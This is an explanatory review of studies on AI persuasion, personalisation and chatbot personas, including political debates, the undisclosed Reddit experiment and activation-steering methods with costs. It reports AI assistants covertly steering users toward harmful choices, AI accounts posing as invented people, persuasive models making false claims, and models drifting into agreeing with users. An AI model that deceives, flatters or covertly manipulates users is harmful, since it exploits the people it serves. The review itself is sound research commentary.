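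A correlation of 0.41 is large by Funder and Ozer's standards. It means that people who rate a message highly also tend to be more favourable to what it recommends, but it doesn't show which of two messages works better, which is what a company wants to know. Suppose some of the insurer's customers read a calm paragraph about hospital bills and others read an alarming one. In both groups, people who already want insurance may give higher ratings and buy more policies, which would produce a strong correlation. The calm paragraph could still have the higher average rating while the alarming one sells more.

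Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, found a milder version of this with real money. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read six appeals for cancer charities and could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, wrote half the appeals and humans wrote the rest. Some appeals were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religion, and some suited a very different person, but none were tailored to personality.

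Tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones in the first experiment. In the second, they received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. People gave more to appeals they found persuasive, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.38 in the two experiments. But tailoring did not significantly raise the persuasiveness ratings of either the human or the GPT-4.5 appeals, even in the second experiment, where it raised donations.

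Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 appeals, but the second used new human-written ones. Caffier and colleagues think tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. But the gain from tailoring did not differ detectably between human and GPT-4.5 appeals, so this explanation is uncertain. GPT-4.5 appeals written for the wrong kind of person had a more consistent effect. People rated them as less persuasive than generic ones in both experiments.

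Ratings can therefore miss a real effect or suggest one that isn't there. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes for this reason. It cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

Accounts of this research differ. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) covers a newer review by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who both worked on the seven experiments. It says the common theme is that individualised messages beat generic ones, though Teeny thinks AI is for now more useful for choosing whom to show an advertisement than for personalising its text.

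Stronger models may change that. ChatGPT followed Simchon and colleagues' instructions much better than GPT-3 had, and current models are far more capable than either. But a better model also writes better generic messages, which tailored messages have to outperform. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's generic appeals 4.94 out of 7 on average and its tailored appeals 4.93.

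## Chatbots that argue from facts about the user

Unlike an advertisement, an assistant can respond to a user's objection with another argument. Several teams have tested whether a model is more persuasive when given facts about the user, such as age, job or politics. Most of their experiments concern politics, and most recorded people's opinions before and after the model tried to persuade them.

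### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They gave each person a randomly chosen side and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent also received six facts about the person from a survey: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

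The best-known result compares GPT-4, given facts about the people it debated, with human opponents who were not given them. The odds that people agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher with GPT-4. (An earlier version of the article gave 81.7%, the figure in EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*.) This is a rise in odds, not in probability. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people agree more with their opponent after debating a human. The odds are 50 to 50, or 1. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.812, and 1.812 ÷ 2.812 is 0.644, so about 64 of every 100 would agree more after debating GPT-4. If the probability had risen by 81.2%, the number would be about 91.

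The gain from 50 to 64 can't be attributed to personal data alone, because the opponent also changed from a human to a model. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds of convincing someone were 22% higher than a human's, a difference that chance could explain. The facts raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, according to Salvi and colleagues' September 2026 correction. If GPT-4 convinced 50 people in 100 without the facts, it would convince about 60 with them, but the true number could be anywhere from 49 to 69. Each of these two groups had only 150 debates, too few to establish whether the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive.

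Human debaters were not detectably more persuasive with the same facts, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to read them and write a reply. GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with and without the facts. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the facts changed which issues it raised, but they did not test this.

### Political messages for one reader

Larger experiments have compared tailored messages directly with untailored ones. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts ran one of these, described in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Their website sent people's survey answers to GPT-4, which immediately wrote each person a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* gives the example of a non-religious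 liberal woman of 28 and a religious conservative man of 61, who would receive very different messages.

The experiment had 8,587 participants. Untailored messages moved opinions by 6.20 percentage points on average and tailored ones by 4.83, though chance could explain the difference. A third group read messages written for somebody with different characteristics, which moved opinions by 3.12 points. GPT-4 could use up to nine facts about a reader, but messages based on nine facts were no more persuasive than messages based on one.

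Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same for everyone. GPT-4 may have inaccurately represented what particular groups believe, or it may have stereotyped groups in ways their members found off-putting. They tested one model and one way of prompting it, and in a later reply to critics they stress that they never concluded that tailoring cannot work.

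*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two preregistered experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view. If the person had none, it argued for a randomly chosen side, although a programming error gave all the neutral people in the first experiment the same side. Some people read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their answers to a long background questionnaire. Two other groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, and the control groups read or chatted about board games.

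The messages and the ordinary persuasive conversations all moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring nor conversation gave a clear advantage. GPT-4 had the background answers in both kinds of conversation, so only a comparison of the two single messages can isolate the effect of tailoring. About 310 people read each of these messages in each experiment. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a smaller gain from tailoring.

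### A small gain among 77,000 people

The largest experiments found a smaller gain. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 models, typically for nine minutes. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the user's initial opinion, and the reasons they gave for it, to the model's prompt. The second was to train the model on conversations labelled with such opinions and nine demographic and political facts about the user. The third was to have a separate model, trained on the same kinds of data, pick the draft reply that seemed most likely to persuade that user.

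Without personalisation, a conversation moved opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added 0.43 points, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments. The gain is real but only about 5% of the effect without personalisation. Nobody has shown that sales follow the same pattern, but if they did, a travel insurer whose assistant sold 100 extra policies by argument alone would sell about 105 extra policies by adding personal data.

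Other changes mattered more. The persuasive effect was 8.3 points when models were simply told to be persuasive and 10.6 when they were told to use facts and evidence. It was lower than 8.3 when they were told to appeal to people's moral values. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The models were also more persuasive in conversation than with a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. This contradicts Argyle and colleagues' finding about conversation, although they used an older model and shorter exchanges.

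The newer version of GPT-4o made more factual claims when it was instructed to concentrate on information, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. A company that wants a persuasive assistant may therefore end up with an inaccurate one, whether or not it knows anything about its users.

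### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalisation on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, accounts run largely by AI joined the discussions.

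The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of comment. For generic comments, the models saw only the post. For personalised ones, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each comment, the system drafted 16 replies, and another model chose the best.

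Personalised comments received a delta 18.0% of the time, generic ones 16.8%, the third kind 9.0%, and ordinary users' comments 2.7%. The results cover 478 posts, so if the three groups were about equal in size, two of them would need to differ by about eight percentage points to rule out chance. Personalised and generic comments differed by 1.2 points, so the experiment can't distinguish a modest benefit from personalisation from no benefit or a modest loss.

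The comparison with ordinary users has two weaknesses. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that some of the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An invented experience may persuade people who would otherwise reject the same argument. The researchers also left out posts that were later deleted, which made up more than half of the 1,061 they had commented on. If people who kept their opinions were more likely to delete their posts, all the AI success rates would be too high.

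The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the moderators called it unauthorised and that the researchers acknowledged they had not disclosed the use of AI. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university told Research Live that they did so "of their own accord" (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The university's ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee's decisions are not legally binding. A data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the apparent profiling of users was also a concern.

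### An assistant that mentions the user's job

The next experiment, in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), used a newer model, GPT-5.4, and a non-political topic. The researchers asked 407 people in the UK about their job or field of study and their hobbies, then had them read about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, but an assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks.

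The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. In the tailored versions, it said it would explain them through the person's background, then used analogies from that field. In the warm versions, it added greetings, praise and emojis. The researchers used a 100-point scale to measure how far people's confidence in the experts fell.

The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each made it about seven points less persuasive, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references can reveal an intention to persuade, and that references to someone's job may seem odd from an otherwise impersonal assistant. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer but contained no more information about the flood barrier. When the researchers controlled for length and readability,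 the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant, so the cause is uncertain.

The tailoring did not detectably change what people decided. With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Participants had no personal stake in the decision, and the assistant's announcement made the tailoring obvious, whereas a company could use the same information without mentioning it.

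### Why the results differ

The table shows what information each model had about the user and how it performed with and without it. Points measure movement on a 100-point scale or the equivalent.

| Experiment | What the model knew about the person | Without tailoring | With tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment, politics | Odds 22% above a human's | Odds 81% above a human's |
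| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine demographic and political facts | 6.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics, including religion, income, occupation and home city, and politics | 2.5 to 4 points | 2.5 to 4 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | 8.5 points | 8.9 points |
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Five characteristics guessed from Reddit posts | Delta for 16.8% of comments | Delta for 18.0% of comments |
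| Yazan and colleagues | Job or field of study, and hobbies | Most persuasive version | About 7 points lower in a neutral tone |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. The two most striking figures, the 81.2% and the Reddit accounts' success against ordinary users, compare a model with humans. The gains look much smaller or less certain when the comparison is with the same model without personal data. Yazan and colleagues describe three political experiments by another team that seemed to show personalisation was the most effective strategy. When that team added a group that received untailored answers, it found no significant difference.

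Chance accounts for more of the difference between the studies' results. A true gain of about half a point, like the one in the largest experiments, would be too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect and is compatible with Hackenburg and Margetts' result. The intervals in the debate and Reddit experiments are also wide enough to include a small gain.

The kind of data may also matter. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that facts such as age help persuade people only if they consider those facts important to who they are. They expect personality or moral values to work better. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models even more specific data, the user's own reasons for an opinion, and still found only a small gain in persuasion.

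One likely reason is that even an "untailored" chatbot gets information about the user from what they write. Plain GPT-4 could read its opponent's arguments during the debate, and the generic Reddit model could read the whole post. People reveal what matters to them when they explain their opinions, and their age or ethnicity may add little to that. Similarly, the travel insurer's customer has told the assistant that she is going to Thailand and fears a hospital bill. Those facts are more useful for selling her a policy than her age group is.

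The effect of tailoring differs by topic. In Hackenburg and Margetts' study, untailored messages about sanctions against China moved opinions by 11.9 points, and tailored ones by only 7.3. A model that already has a strong general argument may become less persuasive if it chooses a different one for each reader. On digital privacy, the tailored messages did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the messages worked on renewable energy, which most participants already supported.

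Short replies may explain why tailoring looks more useful in Salvi and colleagues' debates than elsewhere. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments carefully, and facts about the opponent might have helped. A model with space for 25 factual claims can try many arguments on everyone. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying the length of the replies.

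### Assistants with hidden aims

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied assistants that secretly worked against the user. Its 233 participants considered imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an excessive product or blaming oneself for a conflict.

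One assistant tried to help the user. Another had instructions to covertly steer the user towards a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus established psychological tactics. The assistants differed in their aims and tactics, so comparing them can't show whether knowing more about a user would have made them more effective.

In the purchasing scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second assistant and 28.3% with the helpful one. (The article's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The psychological tactics did not detectably change these rates. Nobody made the decisions without an assistant, so part of each gap may be due to the helpful assistant protecting people from harmful options.

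Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchasing scenarios, 13% of those who used the second assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 29% of those who used the assistant with psychological tactics. The tactics may therefore have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it work better. People might have been more careful with real money at stake.

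Sabour and colleagues also found that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches in the purchasing scenarios. The link was weak, and the researchers examined many personal characteristics, so it could easily be a coincidence. If it is real, a company that could recognise people with low self-esteem might know whom to target.

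## Chatbots given a personality like the user's

A deployer can also change the personality an assistant presents without changing its arguments. The main reason to expect this to work is the similarity-attraction hypothesis from social psychology, that people are drawn to others who share their attitudes, values or traits. If it holds for assistants, the travel insurer should give a quiet customer a quiet assistant, which she might trust more and perhaps buy more from. The rival idea, complementarity, is that people get on best with someone whose traits complete their own.

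### Early experiments with voices, text and robots

In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) tested the similarity-attraction hypothesis on 48 people, some dominant and some submissive. They found that a few cues were enough to give a computer a personality, and that people responded to it as they would to a similar human personality.

The best-known test used synthesised voices. Nass and Lee (2000), in *Does computer-generated speech manifest personality?*, had extraverts and introverts listen to five book reviews on a shopping website. Everyone heard the same words, read in either an extraverted or an introverted manner. People recognised the voice's personality and responded better when it resembled their own. Nass and Lee (2001), in *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?*, report that the preference extended to the reviews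 and to the person who had supposedly written them.

Later results are mixed. *Vibe Check* describes an experiment by Shumanov and Johnson in which people were more willing to buy when a customer service chatbot was about as extraverted as they were. In another experiment, people disclosed more about themselves to a chatbot that was as dominant as they were, which would also help a company that wanted to profile them. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites similar findings for drivers and in-car assistants. But Isbister and Nass found that people tended to prefer an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own.

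People also differed in whether they preferred robots with personalities like their own. In *Do We Really Like Robots that Match our Personality?*, Craenen, Deshmukh and colleagues had 30 people rate 45 robot gestures. For 24 of the people, the rating was related to how similar the robot's personality seemed to their own. Fifteen of those 24 liked the robot more when it seemed similar and nine liked it less, so an average over all 30 would hide both groups.

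People can also prefer an assistant with a personality like their own without being more persuaded by it. Eder and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Peter Ruijten in which dominant people preferred a dominant restaurant-ranking system and submissive people preferred a submissive one, but matching the system's personality to the user's did not make it more persuasive.

### A thousand conversations with GPT-5

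In their large test, Eder and colleagues measured the extraversion of a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK and asked each person four questions about one of five topics, such as higher taxes on the rich or the use of animals in research. Each then discussed the topic with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The system prompt made the model extraverted or introverted and told it to argue for or against the proposition; both were assigned at random. Afterwards, people rated the chatbot and answered the four questions again.

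The researchers chose extraversion because people easily notice it in a model's writing and because it had worked in experiments on message matching. The extraverted chatbot wrote lines like "Exactly! Social media amplifies voices instantly." The introverted one was more measured and often began with phrases like "I see your point, but". A second copy of GPT-5 read 50 simulated conversations and identified the persona correctly in 47.

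The opinion scale ran from −2 to +2. On average, people moved 0.198 towards the extraverted chatbot's side and 0.200 towards the introverted one's, or about 5% of the scale. Whether the chatbot's personality resembled the user's made no detectable difference to how far people moved.

This result rules out a large effect but not a modest one. The article's regression results suggest that final opinions varied by about 0.62 of a point among people who started from the same position and whose chatbots argued the same side. With that much variation, two groups of 500 would have to differ by about 0.08 of a point to reach statistical significance. Matching could therefore have made the chatbot a third more persuasive, or a third less, without the experiment detecting it. A 5% gain, like the one from personal data in the largest political experiments, would have been far too small to detect.

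The ratings showed no sign of similarity-attraction either. Extraverts and introverts rated the extraverted chatbot similarly, but introverts rated the introverted chatbot lower than extraverts did for competence, trust, warmth and satisfaction. The regression results can be used to calculate the average ratings, out of 5, for an introvert one point below the middle of the extraversion scale and an extravert one point above it.

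| User | Trust in extraverted chatbot | Trust in introverted chatbot | Satisfaction with extraverted chatbot | Satisfaction with introverted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introvert | 3.47 | 3.17 | 3.53 | 3.12 |
| Extravert | 3.39 | 3.56 | 3.65 | 3.60 |

Both introverts and extraverts gave higher trust ratings to the chatbot with the opposite personality, which suggests complementarity, but the extraverts' preference was small enough to be chance. Introverts were clearly more satisfied with the extraverted chatbot, while extraverts were about equally satisfied with either. A company that wanted satisfied users could therefore give everyone the extraverted chatbot without having to guess their personalities.

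Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a chatbot that was also reserved. People did take slightly more turns with the extraverted chatbot (6.25 on average, against 5.68), though the difference did not depend on their own personality. Eder and colleagues also suggest that people have grown used to outgoing assistants and now expect them.

The prompts may also have changed more than extraversion. When the model filled in the full Big Five questionnaire, the extraverted version also scored as more agreeable, conscientious and open, and less neurotic. Introverts may have disliked something else about the introverted chatbot, such as a lack of friendliness.

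One possible reason extraversion mattered for the iPhone advertisements but not for the chatbots is that the advertisements appealed to different motives, while the chatbots argued about taxes or animal research in different tones. A sociable person may care about a phone that keeps them in touch with friends, but a lively tone does not make a tax policy more attractive to them.

### Agreement and persuasion

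Shared opinions had a much larger effect on the ratings than shared personality. The standardised coefficients for shared opinions were 0.19 for competence, 0.22 for trust and 0.16 for satisfaction, while those for shared personality were between −0.05 and −0.07. An assistant gains more trust by agreeing with the user than by imitating the user's temperament, and some models learn to agree with users without anyone intending it.

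People also rated chatbots as more persuasive when the chatbots agreed with them, although chatbots that disagreed shifted their opinions further. The regression results imply that when a chatbot supported a proposition, people one point against it moved 0.38 points towards the chatbot's side, while people one point in favour did not move. When the chatbot opposed the proposition, those in favour moved 0.32 points towards its side and those already against moved 0.11.

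This is partly unsurprising, since a person who already agrees hears little that is new and may call the arguments persuasive because they seem obviously right. Eder and colleagues considered whether people who agreed had no room left on the scale to move further, but only 3% had reached the end. The researchers suggest that models may be unusually good at persuading people who disagree with them, and that people are bad at noticing when an AI has influenced them.

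A more mundane explanation, which they don't discuss, is regression to the mean. Answers to a short questionnaire contain some random error, so people with extreme scores tend to score nearer the middle the second time. Suppose a man usually scores 0.8 for his opinion of space exploration, but happens to score 1.0 before the chat. He will probably score about 0.8 afterwards, whatever the chatbot argues. The drop of 0.2 would look like persuasion if the chatbot had argued against space exploration, and like resistance if it had argued in favour.

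In the experiment, people whose opinions differed by one point before the chat differed by about 0.85 of a point afterwards, on average. Error in the answers to four questions could easily produce that shrinkage. A comparison group that answered twice without hearing an argument would have shown how much of the shrinkage was error, but the experiment had none. This problem doesn't affect the average movement of 0.2, because the chatbot's side was random, so the errors cancel out.

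### A gloomy charity fundraiser

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots more like an alarming insurance assistant in *The Bots of Persuasion*. They had GPT-4o raise money for an invented wildlife charity. Each of its eight personas was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The pessimistic personas were instructed never to mention hope and to dwell on loss and death. All eight were allowed to invent realistic data and stories.

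The 360 participants, from the UK and the EU, had all given to charity before. Each chatted with one persona for three minutes, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. The experiment did not match personas to users, so it tests whether a persona can influence people in general.

Donations did not differ significantly across the eight personas (p = 0.07; chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 7% of the time). People gave somewhat more to the pessimistic personas than to the optimistic ones. The article reports a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The other two choices made no detectable difference to donations.

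In a separate check with 193 people, 89% recognised whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% recognised whether it was authoritative or submissive. When the chatbot was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than one in four people noticed that it was submissive. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the effect of a chatbot's authoritativeness.

The pessimistic personas had clearer effects on how people felt. Participants trusted them less (by 0.22 of a point), thought them less competent (by 0.37), and reported a noticeably worse mood after the chat. Genç and colleagues warn of "affective dark patterns", designs that manipulate people by making them feel bad. They suggest that a gloomy chatbot lowers people's mood and that people donate to feel better.

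The donation results give this warning little support. They run against the researchers' own prediction that optimism would raise more money. The researchers also tested three choices, and if none had any effect, at least one would still have a p-value below 0.05 about one time in seven. The article states at one point that people gave "significantly more" to the pessimistic personas, but its own figures do not show this.

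People in a better mood also gave more, by €0.52 for each point on the mood scale, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people gave to relieve a bad mood. People who trusted the chatbot gave more too. A gloomy persona that lowers both mood and trust should reduce donations unless it helps in some other way, such as by making the animals' need seem more urgent. Genç and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether mood explains the donations.

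The possible gain, a correlation of about 0.10, is small but worth testing in a larger experiment. This experiment does show that a persona can make people feel worse within three minutes, which harms users even if the persona raises no extra money.

### How much personality do people want?

Assistants that plan or book things need less drama. In *Vibe Check*, Hasibur Rahman and Smit Desai had 150 Americans plan a day in New York with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One version was low on all five traits, one medium and one high. (They scored emotional stability instead of neuroticism, so the high version was calm as well as outgoing, friendly, diligent and curious.)

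People liked the medium version best. Its median likeability score was 4.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the high version and 4.0 for the low one. One participant compared the high version to a "teenage cheerleader". The medium version beat the low one on all six ratings, including trust, enjoyment and willingness to use the assistant again, but it beat the high version only on likeability and intelligence.

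The comparison with the low version was rather unfair, because being low on every trait made it disorganised, unfriendly and anxious as well as quiet. Few people would want that from a travel assistant. The comparison between medium and high is more informative because it suggests that people can tire of traits they would normally welcome.

Rahman and Desai also calculated how closely each user's personality matched the assistant's. Each trait runs from 1 to 5, and the score compares the five differences between user and assistant with the largest differences possible:

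alignment = 1 − √(sum of the five squared differences) / √80

An alignment of 1 is a perfect match. For a user who scores 4 on every trait, the medium version, at 3 on every trait, differs by 1 on each, so its alignment is 1 − √5/√80, or 0.75. The high version, at 5, has the same alignment. The low version, at 1, differs by 3 on each trait, so its alignment is 0.25.

Better-aligned users gave higher ratings, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. But alignment depended heavily on which version a person got. Median alignment was 0.72 for users of the medium version, 0.54 for the high version and 0.30 for the low one. Of the users the researchers call "well-aligned", 77% had used the medium version. These users may have given high ratings because the medium version was better for everybody.

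When Rahman and Desai controlled for the chatbot's version, alignment explained only another 0.9% to 2.5% of the variation in the ratings they report. This effect was statistically significant only for trust, and only by one of the two tests they give. They describe alignment as a "trust slider" that could be used to manipulate people. The experiment shows that people trust some personas more than others, but gives little evidence that matching the persona to the user increases trust further. It also didn't measure whether a trusted assistant could get anyone to buy something they didn't need.

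### Four weeks with a warm chatbot

A three-minute chat is very different from using an assistant every day. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) raises the possibility that matching a message's style to the reader's traits has a modest benefit each time, and that these benefits add up over many messages.

The best evidence about longer use comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their experiment, 2,028 people in the UK talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers set its warmth to one of five levels by directly changing the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user, while the cool ones were formal and distant. The researchers assigned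 warmth at random, so this experiment also did not match the persona to the user.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than before and the cool ones more so. They never rated the warm versions as more helpful.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used a warm version were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. They relied on the chatbot slightly more, by 2.7 points on a measure that included acting on its advice. For about 23% of all participants, attachment grew while enjoyment fell. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cool one, one more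 developed this pattern.

The moderately warm version produced the most engagement and attachment, while the warmest one put some people off. The New York trip planners also preferred a medium personality. Using a warm chatbot for four weeks brought no detectable improvement in people's emotional health, loneliness or social life.

Kirk and colleagues had another 1,506 people hold a single conversation with a chatbot and questioned them a month later. The warmth of that conversation had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship. Short experiments can therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a persona and miss the attachment that develops later.

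Half of the participants had a chatbot that could see their earlier conversations. They rated its memory at 84 out of 100, while the other participants rated theirs at 33. Having memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend but made little difference to most outcomes. Even without memory, people thought the warm versions were more personalised than the cool ones, so a company may get some of the benefits of personalisation from friendliness alone.

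Nobody tried to sell the participants anything, so the experiment can't show whether attachment makes users easier to persuade. That question matters more for a companion app than for the travel insurer, whose customers might talk to its assistant only once a year.

### What a company could still try

Shumanov and Johnson's result on willingness to buy is the main evidence that matching a chatbot's personality to the user's might be profitable, and the larger experiments did not test purchases. Eder and colleagues deliberately chose topics that were not very sensitive, and neither the user nor the persuader had anything to gain or lose in the debate. They varied only extraversion and warn that agreeableness or openness might work differently. None of the larger experiments varied neuroticism, the trait the insurer wants to use, on its own.

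The researchers also wrote their personas in advance, whereas a company could use its sales records to find which persona sells best to each type of customer. For example, it might try eight personas on each of ten customer types.

That search would need a lot of customers. Suppose half of them normally buy a policy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a persona that raises this to 55%, the company would need about 1,560 customers in each group it compares. Testing eighty combinations of customer type and persona would take about 125,000 conversations, more than 100 times as many as Eder and colleagues had. A large insurer could manage that in the ordinary course of business. Some of the winning personas would have won by luck, so the company would have to test them again on new customers to measure the real gain.

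## How a model's personality is set, and what it costs

A company that wants to try eight personas on its customers can create each one by describing it in a system prompt, altering the model's internal activity while it generates text, or training the model further. All three methods can shift the model's Big Five personality traits, and none is expensive for a business. They differ more in who can use them and what else they change than in price.

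### A description in the system prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on all the text before it. The system prompt comes first in that text. If the insurer writes "You are calm and patient" there, calm wording becomes more likely in every reply, though the model itself stays the same.

A longer description in the prompt sets a model's personality better than a single adjective. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download. The model answered roughly 90 questions per trait about everyday situations, and its marks for the high and low ends of each trait were added to give a score out of 10. Prompts with one adjective averaged 8.39 and did worst on openness (6.31) and neuroticism (7.18). Prompts with a longer description, written by a model, averaged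 9.43. Stronger models follow such descriptions closely. Eder and colleagues' two prompts moved GPT-5's extraversion score almost from one end of the scale to the other.

A personality set by a prompt can fade. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) note in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that models often drift out of character in long conversations. A small change to a prompt can also have large and unexpected effects. Frising and Balcells (2025) give an example in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*: xAI's chatbot, Grok, began praising Hitler in 2025 after changes to its system prompt.

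### Adding a persona vector

Activation steering sets a model's personality without a description of the character in the prompt. As a model processes a token, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. A persona vector is a list of the same length that corresponds to a character trait.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced Anthropic's persona vectors in 2025, and Feng and colleagues used the same procedure to make vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait. For nervousness, it works roughly like this:

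1. A strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for nervous answers and the other discourages them. The model also writes forty questions that might bring out the trait.
2. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, while software records its activations.
3. The software averages the activations over the nervous answers, does the same for the other answers, and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is the persona vector, v.
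4. When the target model later talks to a user, the software adds a multiple of v to the activations, h, at one chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers the model in the opposite direction. For example, suppose a model had two activations instead of 4,096. If the averages are (3, 1) for the nervous answers and (1, 2) for the others, the vector is the difference, (2, −1). If the activations at some point in a reply are (2, 2), steering with α = 0.5 changes them to (3, 1.5), and the later layers use these new values.

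Feng and colleagues tested their vectors on the other twenty questions. A second model scored the answers for nervousness from 0 to 100, and the average rose from 13 without steering to 46 with α = 1 and 97 with α = 2. The score for being outgoing rose from 45 to 98. Self-interest rose only from 8 to 21, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training. That resistance would not protect the insurer's customers much, because an assistant can alarm them just by sounding worried, without being selfish.

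The same team also automated the choice of personality. Before each reply, the model reads the conversation and picks a strength between −2 and 2 for each trait, and the software adds the corresponding mix of vectors. Across 800 test scenarios, the steered replies beat the unsteered ones 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. In these scenarios the model played characters such as an overwhelmed food-truck owner, so it chose a personality to suit the character's situation, not the user. A deployer could probably make it suit the user by rewriting the instructions for choosing trait strengths.

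### The price of a vector and the price of a prompt

A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) performs about 16 billion operations per token, or two per parameter. Adding a vector takes 4,096 more, about one for every four million. At two bytes per number, the vector occupies about 8 kilobytes. Vectors for both ends of all five traits would occupy about 80 kilobytes, less than a small photograph.

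Making a vector is cheap too. Five pairs of prompts and twenty questions give 200 answers. If each answer is 300 tokens long, the model writes 60,000 tokens, which takes less than an hour on one graphics card. Finding the best layer and strength takes longer. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports that this took 9.6 hours per trait for an 8-billion-parameter model on one data-centre graphics card. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $29.

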